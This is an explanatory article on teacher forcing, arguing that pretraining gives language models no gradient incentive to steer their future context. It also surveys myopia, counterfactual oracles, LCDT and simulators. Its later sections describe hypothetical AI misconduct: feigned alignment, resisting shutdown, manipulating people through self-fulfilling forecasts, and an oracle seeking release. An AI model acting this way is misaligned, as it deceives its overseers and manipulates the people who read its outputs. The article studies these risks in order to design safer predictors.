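# Teacher forcing and whether language models have an incentive to steer their own future context

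## How is a language model trained, and what is teacher forcing?

Teacher forcing trains a sequence model to predict each item from the true items before it, rather than from its own earlier predictions. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training this way on existing text. During this training, a model's predictions never become part of what it reads next, so some AI safety researchers argue that nothing rewards the model for predictions that would make later text easier to predict. Whether they are right, and how much safety would follow, depends on how the training works.

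### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model takes in a stretch of text, called the context, and returns a probability for every word that could follow. In their running example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and a model with a toy vocabulary of four words gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

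Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token. Words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens. In a German example from Jurafsky and Martin, twelve words become 27 tokens. The examples below treat every word as one token.

A model that predicts one token at a time still assigns a probability to a whole text, by the chain rule of probability:

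P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the equation holds exactly for any distribution over sequences, so some next-token predictor could reproduce any kind of text, including text that took its writer a lot of planning.

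### The loss and the update

Training needs a score for each prediction. The usual score is the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

loss at position t = −log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁)

If the next word in the text is "all", the toy model's loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Because the logarithm turns the product above into a sum, lowering the total loss on a text is the same as raising the probability of the whole text.

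The model is a neural network with many adjustable values, called weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens. For each weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which is called a gradient update.

The effect is easiest to see at the end of the network, where the model turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The four scores in the example are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. For the true word, "all", the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is the word's probability minus one, here −0.56. For each other word, the gradient is that word's probability. A step against the gradient therefore raises the score of "all" and lowers the other three. If training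 could subtract these gradients directly from the scores, the probability of "all" would rise from 0.44 to about 0.64. Real steps are much smaller, change the weights rather than the scores, and combine the gradients from many predictions. Each update to the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used 3.2 million tokens.

### One sentence, twice

Take the sentence "So long and thanks for all", and suppose that after "So long" the model gives most of its probability to "as".

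In training, the next word of the text is "and". The model returns probabilities for the next word, and the program computes the loss from the probability of "and" without sampling a word. The program then goes on to the next position, where the context is "So long and". The model's preference for "as" affects the loss, and through the loss the weights, but it doesn't put "as" in the context.

Generation starts from the same weights and the same two words, but no existing text supplies the next word. Instead, the program picks a word at random according to the model's probabilities, most likely "as", and adds it to the context. The model then predicts the next word from "So long as", and the sentence departs from the training text.

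| Context in training | True next word | Context in generation | Sampled word |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | long | So | long |
| So long | and | So long | as |
| So long and | thanks | So long as | you |
| So long and thanks | for | So long as you | are |

In autoregressive generation, the model produces text by repeatedly sampling a token and adding it to the context for the next prediction. There is no true next word to compare the prediction with, so there is no loss and the weights don't change.

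Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that debates about next-token prediction often conflate teacher forcing with generation. In their notation, a model under teacher forcing predicts the token rᵢ from the true tokens before it, r₁ to rᵢ₋₁, while a model generating text samples r̂ᵢ based on its own earlier outputs, r̂₁ to r̂ᵢ₋₁. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation contexts exposure bias.

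### Where the method came from

The procedure resembles a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, which Jurafsky and Martin use to introduce pretraining. A player guesses a hidden text letter by letter and, after each mistake, learns the correct letter before going on. In Shannon's example, the player missed the first three letters of "ROOM", was told each one, and then guessed the M correctly. The player always worked from the correct text so far, so an early mistake did not spoil the later guesses.

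The name "teacher forcing" is usually credited to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own activity into the next step. Early in training its outputs are poor, and feeding them back in gives every later step bad input. The remedy is to continue the computation with the correct value, called the teacher signal, instead of the network's output, as the 1989 paper explains in a passage reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* Williams and Zipser described the technique as already in frequent use. The name is also at least slightly older than their paper, since Pearlmutter (1988), in *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a technical report dated 31 December 1988, lists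 teacher forcing among its extensions of the basic method.

Teacher forcing also lets transformers, the type of network in most current language models, compute thousands of predictions in parallel during training. The whole training text exists in advance, so the correct context for every position is available at once, and a mask hides from each position the tokens that come after it. If each prediction depended on the model's own output at the previous position, the network would have to compute them one at a time. Chatbots produce their answers token by token because, during generation, each new token does depend on the ones the model has already produced.

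Teacher forcing can keep a model from learning to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write down the one that ends at a given goal. During training, teacher forcing shows the model the true path so far, so every step after the first is trivial because only one edge leads onward. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the models they trained failed to learn it. The chain rule guarantees that a good next-token predictor exists, but not that training with teacher forcing will find it.

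All of this describes pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model, in what Jurafsky and Martin describe as three stages. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text is now a collection of instructions with suitable responses. In preference alignment, developers use pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to train the model to produce responses more like the chosen ones. Finally, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, trains it to reason. A property of pretraining may not carry over to these later stages.

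### The worry, and three kinds of short-sightedness

A system scored on how accurately it predicts can improve by learning more about what will happen, but it might also improve by making what happens easier to predict. For example, a program that chooses which articles to show a reader and predicts which ones they will open becomes more accurate if it learns the reader's tastes or if its choices narrow them.

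A language model could steer its own later input, meaning that it chooses an output because of its effect on what the model will later see or have to predict. Suppose a developer scored a model by its total loss over 100 tokens of text that the model itself had written. To use invented figures, ordinary prose might have a loss of 2 per token, or 200 in total. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, but if it starts a phrase that then repeats at a loss of 0.1 per token, the total is about 15. Under that scoring rule, the model could lower its total loss by writing an unlikely word that leads to repetitive text. Under teacher forcing it can't do this, because the true token enters the context regardless of what the model predicted.

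Alignment researchers have often discussed this as "myopia". They hoped that a suitably short-sighted system would have no motive for deceptive alignment, which means behaving well in training to pursue other goals later. The word covers several properties, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) separates three of them. The post's authorship is uncertain. Its byline is janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, and commenters treated it as janus's work. But the acknowledgements thank janus as a reviewer, and according to a closing note, GPT-4 wrote most of the text from a human's ideas. One commenter had noticed that the style was unlike janus's other writing.

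Pretraining rewards a language model for anticipation, which is computing what is likely to come later because it helps to predict the present token. For example, working out how the opponent would reply helps the model predict the next move in the record of a chess game. Pretraining therefore does not produce the simplest kind of myopia, which is not thinking about the future at all.

A model could also be myopic in the sense that its computation serves only the accuracy of its next prediction. According to janus, transformers are not myopic in this sense either. A transformer can use intermediate results from earlier positions, so training adjusts those results to improve later predictions as well as the immediate one. When the next token is easy to predict, the network may use much of its computation to prepare for harder ones, and it may even lose a little accuracy now to gain more later.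 Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher, replied under the post that this tradeoff arises only when the network's capacity is limited, since with unlimited capacity it could do both jobs fully. The post also mentions informal experiments with transformers whose training blocked this kind of preparation. The restriction reduced performance slightly in a model with 117 million weights and more in larger ones, up to 1.5 billion, but janus gives no measurements and warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

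The remaining property is consequence-blindness, which means that a model chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. Oesterheld's reply illustrates this with training data made of pairs of numbers. Whenever the first number is 0, the second is always 0; whenever the first is 1, the second varies in some complicated way. A predictor that steered would output 0 for the first number more often than the data warrant, because the second number would then be easier to predict. A consequence-blind predictor would give 0 the probability the evidence supports. A commenter under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* observed that people who worry about myopia often have in mind that a model trained to reduce its errors will write unlikely words if these make the later text more predictable.

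The dispute about steering is about whether language models are consequence-blind, meaning that they don't choose words for their effects. A consequence-blind model may still anticipate the end of a paragraph from its first word, and compute something at one token that is useful fifty tokens later. janus holds that pretraining on human text is consequence-blind as a training goal, but that a trained model need not share the properties of the goal that shaped it. A model that did share them would still write some harmful text, because an accurate predictor of people who seek power will produce text in which they seek it.

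## Why does this training not reward steering later text?

Pretraining does not reward steering later text, because the gradient of the loss contains no term that would reward it. A few lines of calculus show why, and what kind of training would include such a term.

### The loss on a fixed corpus

Let D be the distribution of texts in the training corpus, θ the model's weights, and x_<t the tokens of a text before position t. Pretraining lowers the average loss over texts from D:

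L(θ) = E_{x∼D} [ Σ_t −log p_θ(x_t | x_<t) ]

E_{x∼D} means the average over texts x from D, and p_θ is the probability that the model assigns. The weights θ occur in only one place, inside the logarithm. D doesn't depend on them, because the corpus already exists when training begins. The gradient therefore passes straight through the average:

∇L(θ) = E_{x∼D} [ Σ_t −∇log p_θ(x_t | x_<t) ]

Each term in the training loss depends on the probability the model gave to one corpus token, given the corpus tokens before it. The model's prediction at position 5 doesn't change the context at position 6, so no term can reward the prediction for steering later text. This is true at every step of training, whatever the weights are.

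Grouping the loss by context leads to the same conclusion:

L(θ) = Σ_c D(c) × (average loss on the token after c)

Here D(c) is how often the context c occurs in the corpus. The model's predictions don't change D(c), so steering can't lower the loss by making hard contexts rarer and easy ones more common. The model can lower its loss only by predicting better within each context.

The best prediction within a context is also easy to find. The average loss after c is the sum of two quantities:

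average loss after c = H(D(·|c)) + KL(D(·|c) ‖ p_θ(·|c))

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is in the corpus, and the model can't change it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus's frequencies. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the corpus's frequencies in every context, and shifting a prediction away from them for any purpose raises the loss. In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) writes the loss for two-token texts this way, as the divergence on the first token plus the divergence on the second, averaged over the true first token.

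*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander et al., 2025) points out that teacher forcing follows automatically from this loss. The loss scores a model by the log-probability of a given text, and the chain rule conditions each token on the given tokens before it.

### What sampling from the model would add

Now suppose that the program lets the model write a text y token by token and computes a loss ℓ_t at each position for the model's prediction there. The program needs some outside standard for what should come next in a context the model wrote, such as the probabilities of another model. The average loss is now

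J(θ) = E_{y∼p_θ} [ Σ_t ℓ_t(y_<t; θ) ]

The weights occur in two places, in the losses and in the distribution that the contexts come from. To differentiate an average over a distribution that itself depends on θ, one uses the fact that ∇p = p ∇log p:

∇ E_{y∼p_θ}[f(y)] = Σ_y f(y) ∇p_θ(y) = E_{y∼p_θ}[ f(y) ∇log p_θ(y) ]

Applied to J, this gives

∇J(θ) = E_{y∼p_θ} [ Σ_t ∇ℓ_t + Σ_t ∇log p_θ(y_t | y_<t) × (ℓ_t₊₁ + ℓ_t₊₂ + … ) ]

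The sum of ∇ℓ_t improves the model's predictions in whatever contexts arise, much as pretraining does. The rest of the gradient is the score-function term, which multiplies the gradient of each sampled token's log-probability by the losses that come after it. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the general rule that, in any computation with random choices, the log-probability gradient of each choice is weighted only by the losses that choice can influence.

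The score-function term rewards steering. Log losses are never negative, so a step against the gradient lowers the probability of the sampled tokens, and lowers it more for tokens that lead to high losses. Because the probabilities must add up to one, tokens that lead to low losses become more likely. Schulman and colleagues show that subtracting a constant from the losses leaves the average gradient unchanged, so only the differences between losses matter. Many reinforcement learning methods use the same term, with a reward in place of the negative loss.

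### A two-token example

Suppose a corpus consists of two-token texts. The first token is A or B, each half the time. A is always followed by the same token, while B is followed by one of eight other tokens, all equally likely. The best possible loss on the second token is therefore 0 bits after A and 3 bits after B. Suppose also that a model gives A probability q and achieves the best possible loss on the second token.

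With teacher forcing, half of the contexts for the second prediction are A and half are B, whatever q is:

loss = −0.5 log₂ q − 0.5 log₂(1 − q) + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3

The second token contributes a constant 1.5 bits. The best q is 0.50, and the total loss is 2.5 bits.

Suppose instead that the second loss depends on the first token the model itself samples, and that the text then continues as the corpus would: with the one certain token if the model wrote A, and with one of the eight if it wrote B. The model writes B with probability 1 − q, so

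loss = −0.5 log₂ q − 0.5 log₂(1 − q) + 3(1 − q)

The best q is now about 0.81. This value adds 0.36 bits of loss on the first token but removes 0.94 bits on the second, so the total falls to 1.92 bits.

| Probability of A | Loss on first token | Second loss, true first token | Total | Second loss, sampled first token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.65 | 1.07 | 1.50 | 2.57 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
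| 0.81 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 2.85 | 0.57 | 1.92 |
| 0.95 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 3.70 | 0.15 | 2.35 |

The score-function term accounts for the whole difference. The model samples B with probability 1 − q, the loss that follows is 3, and the derivative of the natural logarithm of 1 − q is −1/(1 − q). The product of these three is −3, which is the derivative of 3(1 − q). At q = 0.50 the slope of the first token's loss is zero, so this term makes training raise q. As q grows, that slope increases until it cancels the −3 at q = 0.81.

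A program can also sample the first token, compute the second loss from it, and put a stop-gradient at the sample, which treats the token as if it had come from outside. The 3(1 − q) still counts towards the reported loss, but it no longer affects the update to q. Training settles at 0.50 again, although a lower total was available.

Leaving out the score-function term is a design choice. *MIRROR* (2026), a method for personalising language models, trains a model on text that the model samples itself, and at each position moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher with more information. The method treats the sampled text as fixed and omits the score-function term because estimates of it are very noisy. Omitting the term is also easier, because picking a token is a discrete choice that ordinary differentiation doesn't pass through, so a programmer who wants the term has to add it.

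Without the term, the updates may not be the gradient of any loss, as *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) shows for this kind of training. The two-token example makes this plausible. The second predictor's updates depend on q, because q determines how often it is trained on A and B, but q's updates don't depend on the second predictor. If both updates were derivatives of a single function, the dependence would have to go both ways. *Distilling Policy Distillation* fixes this by adding a reward equal to minus the next step's loss. In the example, that would be a penalty of 3 for writing B, which restores the incentive to write A.

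Steering is also possible only if later text depends on what the model wrote. Huszár analysed an objective in which the model's sampled token replaces the true one in the context, but the target is still the token that came next in the corpus. The sampled token therefore carries no information about the target. In the example above, the lowest possible second loss would be 2.5 bits whether the model wrote A or B, and the best q would return to 0.50, even without a stop-gradient.

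The missing credit can be a defect for engineers who want good generated text. *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (2017) gives an example in which the correct translation is "The cat purrs" and the model has already written "dog" as its second word. Scheduled sampling, which sometimes puts the model's own tokens in the context during training, then raises the probability of "purrs" after "dog". The later error doesn't lower the probability of "dog", the word that caused it. The paper proposes letting the gradient flow back through the earlier choice. A signal that taught the model to avoid words that lead to later errors would be the same kind of signal that pulls q towards 0.81.

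### Shared computation

The example treats the two predictions as separate, but in a transformer the loss on a later token also adjusts earlier intermediate results, so it might leak back and bend an earlier prediction. Caspar Oesterheld built a toy model to examine this, in the comments under janus's post. The data are triples (x, z₁, z₂), and the task is to predict z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. The model has three parts:

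y = f(x)
prediction of z₁ = g₁(y)
prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

The encoder f turns x into an internal representation y, which the predictors g₁ and g₂ both use. Sharing y is efficient because both predictions presumably require interpreting x. The loss on z₁ adjusts f and g₁, while the loss on z₂ adjusts f and g₂. During training, g₂ receives the true z₁ rather than the output of g₁.

Oesterheld's test case uses the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. Let z₁ be the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the one after it, so that for x = 10 the answers are 55 and 89. Suppose that g₁ is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers and g₂ isn't. g₁ could encode the preceding number, 34, in the decimal places of its answer, giving 55.0000000000034, so that g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34.

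Training doesn't produce this trick. g₂ receives the plain 55 from the data instead of g₁'s output, so the hidden digits never reach it. They only make g₁'s answer slightly wrong, and training to reduce the loss on z₁ removes them. Oesterheld adds that g₁ still wouldn't learn to hide the digits if g₂ received its output, because training never uses the loss on z₂ to adjust g₁.

Both losses, however, adjust the encoder. If 34 is useful to g₂, training can lead f to include 34 in y, where g₂ can read it, even if this makes z₁ somewhat worse when capacity is short. In a transformer, the same effect comes from what Wu, Morris and Levine call off-diagonal gradient terms (*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, 2024). Singh, Singh and colleagues note that it can occur even at positions whose own tokens carry no loss (*EKLAV*, 2026).

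But changing the number g₁ emits can't improve the prediction of z₂, because during training that number isn't used as input to later predictions. Fitting f to z₂ can make the predictions of z₁ worse, but training doesn't favour errors that would make z₂ easier to predict.

For f, the lack of a steering incentive depends on g₂ receiving the true z₁. If g₂ received g₁'s output instead, and the gradient passed through it, Oesterheld expects training to push f towards getting g₁ to do calculations that help with z₂. A stop-gradient would prevent that. An ordinary transformer is more like f than g₁ because every loss adjusts the same weights, so the case against a steering incentive depends heavily on its context containing the true tokens. Oesterheld adds that a network could in principle still be far from myopic because of which solutions training finds most easily.

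### Why anticipation still pays

This training can still reward a model for looking ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is "an" if "accountant" is coming and "a" if "bookkeeper" is. A model that works out the noun first will predict the article better, which immediately lowers its loss on that word.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning inside Qwen-3, a family of openly available language models. They found internal features that represent "accountant" before the model has produced the article, and that raise the probability of "an". When they switched such features off, the models became worse at predicting "an". When they amplified the features fivefold in cases where a model had failed, it did much better. The version with 14 billion parameters predicted "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called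 for it, while the two smallest always predicted "a". Planning further ahead was rarer. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones didn't use it to shape the words before the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen call this planning because the later word influences the earlier one, but in the terms used here it is anticipation. People write "an" before "accountant", so a model that predicts "accountant" as a later word should also predict "an" before it. Steering would mean favoring "an" because the text after it is easier to predict, and so giving it more probability than the evidence supports.

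Blondel and colleagues show how much looking ahead the training objective allows for. They compare next-token predictors with energy-based models, which give each complete text a single score and turn the scores into probabilities. They prove that the two can represent the same distributions, provided that the score for each next token v after a context s has this form:

q(s, v) = r(s, v) + V(s followed by v)

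Here r is the token's own contribution to the score of the text, and V is the logarithm of a sum over every way the text could continue. The best next-token predictor's output therefore depends on all of these continuations, even though training evaluates it one token at a time.

V measures the total probability of the continuations, regardless of how easy they are to predict. In the two-token corpus, A has one continuation, which forms a text with probability 1/2. B has eight, each forming a text with probability 1/16. Both totals are 1/2, so looking ahead gives A no advantage. If B had a thousand equally likely continuations, its total would still be 1/2, and teacher forcing would still favour a q of 0.50. An objective that used the model's own first token, with its full gradient, would raise q to about 0.93.

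The equivalence assumes a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly, and real training can fall short of that fit. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn to look ahead in the path puzzle. Blondel and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of reaching the lowest loss rather than to the objective.

### What the argument assumes

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses causal diagrams to prove when a decision-maker could have an incentive to control a variable as a means to its goal. The diagram must contain a chain of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the score. For example, a system could have an incentive to influence its users' opinions only if its decisions can raise its score by way of those opinions. For a language model, the decision is a prediction, the variable is the later context and the score is the later loss. Under teacher forcing, the prediction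 doesn't affect the later context, so the first arrow in the chain is missing.

The argument that this training doesn't reward steering requires the context to consist of true tokens. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes pretraining this way. The two-token example shows that an incentive to steer later text can arise when the context is sampled instead, but sampling alone doesn't create it if the program stops the gradient at the sample.

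The data must also be fixed, which janus states as the assumption that the training data are causally independent of the model's decisions. If a developer published a model's output and then collected it for further training, D would depend on θ, and the formula for ∇L would leave out an effect of the weights on the loss. The program might still compute the same gradient, taking each batch of text as given. The model's outputs would then influence its later training data, but the gradient would not account for that influence.

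Finally, the argument holds only if local gradient updates are all that shapes the model. Each update lowers the loss on the current batch, regardless of how the change will affect later batches. But developers also choose between versions of a model. If they ran several versions for a month and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they could select a version that made its forecasts come true, even if no gradient had rewarded it for that. For this reason, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes a predictor with no stake in outcomes, excludes any signal about the consequences of deployment from the objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep.

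## What would be safe about a predictor that ignores its own effects?

A predictor that ignored its own effects would have no reason to change the world to suit its predictions. That would remove several of the dangers researchers expect from powerful AI systems, such as seeking resources and deceiving their developers. But the model must really ignore its effects for this to hold, and pretraining guarantees only that nothing rewards it for steering its future context. Even a model that ignored its effects could write harmful text.

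### From ignoring effects to safety

Much of the worry about powerful AI concerns instrumental reasons. A system has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it would help achieve something else the system aims for. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any aim, so systems with very different goals might all seek them.

A consequence-blind predictor compares its possible outputs as though its choice had no effect on the rest of the world. It therefore has no instrumental reason to gather resources, as janus argues, because it doesn't treat any output as leading to more of them. For the same reason, it has no instrumental reason to prevent its own shutdown, or to feign agreement with its developers' aims until it can act against them. Feigning agreement gives something up now for a later gain, and the predictor ignores that gain because it would be an effect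 of its output.

The same reasoning applies to self-fulfilling forecasts. Let S(o, w) be the score for forecast o if the world turns out to be w.

A forecaster that weighs its effects maximises E[ S(o, W_o) ]

A consequence-blind forecaster maximises E[ S(o, W) ]

W_o is the world that follows from publishing the forecast o, while W doesn't depend on o. The forecast appears twice in the first expression, so it can score well by fitting the world or by making the world easier to fit. In the second expression, it can score well only by fitting the world.

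The term "consequence-blind" comes from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. If a trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people buy shares and prices rise. Predicting a fall would likewise lead people to sell, and prices would fall. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle should make. A consequence-blind oracle has only one correct forecast, because it treats everything except its own forecast as fixed.

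This argument rules out only instrumental reasons for seeking power. As janus points out, a consequence-blind model could still pursue power as an end in itself. LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, has tried to turn the argument into a formal proof.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a prediction machine that looks harmless but isn't, because people act on its forecasts. Some of the forecasts become self-fulfilling prophecies, which the LessWrong forum's reference page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines as prophecies that become more likely because someone made them.

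The machine could manipulate people by choosing self-fulfilling forecasts. It could also accept worse forecasts for a while to make people more predictable. Late in the story it does something like this, deliberately influencing people's personalities even though this makes its errors larger in the short term.

Fixed training data reward neither route, because the model's forecasts can change neither the recorded events nor the questions that come next.

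A model trained on fixed data can still reason about the effects of its forecasts once people use it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply to the parable, describes one way this could happen. The machine first arrives at a forecast X, but announcing X would lead to X′ instead. Announcing X′ would lead to X″, and so on, until the machine reaches a forecast that would still be right after being announced.

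Training on historical data neither rewards a model for considering the effects of its own predictions nor discourages it from doing so. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the data contain no case in which the model's prediction changed the outcome, and none in which it should have but didn't. A model that ignores its effects and one that allows for them could therefore have the same training loss and behave differently only when people start reading their forecasts.

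John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019) considered a suggested remedy in which the machine's model of the world includes a device called the Predict-O-Matic but doesn't identify that device as the machine itself. According to the later reply, the machine could still search for a self-consistent forecast. Its model only needs to include some device whose predictions always seem to come true. The machine can then look for a future that is consistent with such a device having announced it.

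### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Some researchers have tried to design systems that ignore their own effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would read the answer. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release the oracle, and that the oracle would value release above everything else.

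For each question, a random draw decides whether people will see the answer. Usually they will, and in that case the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before they read it. Occasionally the answer goes only to an automatic system, which waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. I_E is 1 if people never see the answer and 0 if they do. With a suitable scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², the best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because if people read it, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero, and if they don't, the answer is just inaccurate.

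Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that nobody saw, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the correct forecast under this training is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

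The drawback of consequence-blindness, according to janus, is that the model is miscalibrated wherever its predictions affect the outcome. In this example, the only forecast that would still be right after publication is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A forecast of 6 would mislead an investor who wants to know what the company will earn.

For other purposes, a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future dangers hope to prevent what it predicts. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have an incentive to withhold warnings that people would heed. The philosophers King and Mertens think that self-fulfilling predictions, too, can be at fault even though they are true. A forecaster's record of accuracy therefore doesn't show that its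 influence was harmless.

The counterfactual oracle also has to be used carefully. Asking it whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when nobody has seen the answer. The operators must not withhold the first oracle's answer and then ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then predict a world in which people act on the second one's forecast.

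Hudson and Treutlein show how the problem could arise between companies. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effects of its own answer but accounts for the effects of the other's, which people will read. Together they could settle on a self-fulfilling forecast that neither would have reached alone. This wouldn't happen if each oracle predicted prices in a world without any oracles, but Hudson and Treutlein know of no way to train one to do that, and forecasts about such a different world would often be less useful.

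Pretraining resembles the counterfactual oracle in that the model's predictions can't affect the text that scores them. But the oracle also learns from current questions whose answers people would normally read and act on, and its score depends on what happens when they don't. Historical data lack such cases, so the oracle's training gives it an incentive to ignore its own effects that pretraining doesn't provide.

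### An agent that treats other decisions as fixed

Another approach changes how an agent chooses. Under causal decision theory, an agent uses a diagram of what causes what to pick the action whose effects it expects to be best. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a "lonely" version, in which the agent first cuts the last link in every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It replaces each cut link with a fixed estimate of what the other decision will be.

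The post tests the idea on an imitation game, illustrated here with invented payoffs. An agent and a human play five rounds, each choosing between two actions every round. In the first four rounds, the agent knows what the human will choose and earns 1 for choosing the same. In the last round, a match earns 20. The human chooses at random in that round, unless the agent chose differently from the human in every earlier round, in which case the human copies the agent.

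An agent that follows causal decision theory will fail four times on purpose to secure the 20, since playing properly would earn only 4 + 10 = 14 on average. An LCDT agent assumes its earlier choices don't affect the human's last one, so it sees no benefit in failing on purpose and matches the human in all four rounds. Unlike the Predict-O-Matic, it doesn't make errors now to make later predictions easier.

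LCDT cuts only the causal links from an agent's decision to other decisions, so an agent that controls a machine can still aim at the result if no other decision lies in between. A predictor's forecasts, however, affect the world through the people and systems that read them. This is why Hudson and Treutlein treat consequence-blindness in an oracle as equivalent to following LCDT.

The restriction severely limits an agent that has to work with people. An LCDT agent can't even ask someone to open a door, because it assumes the request won't affect what the person does. The safety also depends on the agent's diagram marking people as decision-makers. If the agent represents a person as a mechanism with no agent among its parts, LCDT has no link to cut, and deceiving that person may still help the agent achieve its goal.

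Nobody draws such a diagram for a language model, and its developers don't choose its decision theory. Hubinger and colleagues expect that it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a model learns, if decision theory is the right way to describe a predictor at all. They also find consequence-blindness hard to define, because a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts both through its readers and through other AI systems that try to guess the forecast. Hudson and Treutlein thought that a fully consequence-blind oracle was unlikely to arise by default.

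### The predictor and its characters

Even a consequence-blind language model would write the words of people who seek power. To describe this, janus distinguishes the simulator, the model that makes the predictions, from its simulacra, the characters and processes that appear in the text it produces.

For example, a user might give a model the opening chapters of a novel in which a minister plots to seize the throne. The model may continue with cunning letters that win over the army, since that is what such a minister would write. The letters advance the minister's plan, but the model's training never depended on whether such a plan succeeds. If the opening suggests a tragedy, the model will write the minister's downfall just as readily. It can also write the king's replies, and drop the minister when the scene changes.

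Hubinger and colleagues broadly accept a general version of this claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis". It holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective. Simulating a power-seeking character is therefore poor evidence that the model itself seeks power.

The distinction doesn't protect anyone who receives the text. If a program sent the minister's letters to real generals, they would be as persuasive as if the model had wanted the throne. Even if a simulator did what it was trained to do, developers would still have to get it to produce well-behaved characters consistently, which janus regards as a separate problem.

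### What a pure predictor could still output

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, examines how dangerous this problem could become. It assumes a model that makes each output the best prediction it can and doesn't steer its own future context. Such a model wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. Users put it to work by conditioning, which means supplying a context whose most likely continuation is the text they want.

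However, the most likely author of that text may be an AI. A record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, when the context introduces a document as a full solution to AI alignment, it may be more likely that an AI wrote it, perhaps one that wants to manipulate its readers.

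Suppose, using invented figures, that a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to people finding such a solution within a year, and a one-in-10,000 chance to a hostile superintelligent AI already existing and publishing a convincing fake. Once the document is in the context, the fake is 100 times as likely as the real solution, so the model will probably continue as the hostile AI would. If the users had asked for something that people had a one-in-100 chance of producing, human authors would be 100 times as likely as the AI.

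A model that predicts what a malign superintelligence would write can be dangerous even if it isn't superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher whose advice nobody should trust because they are doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. The training data doesn't need to contain any text by such an AI either, as long as the model can work out that one might exist.

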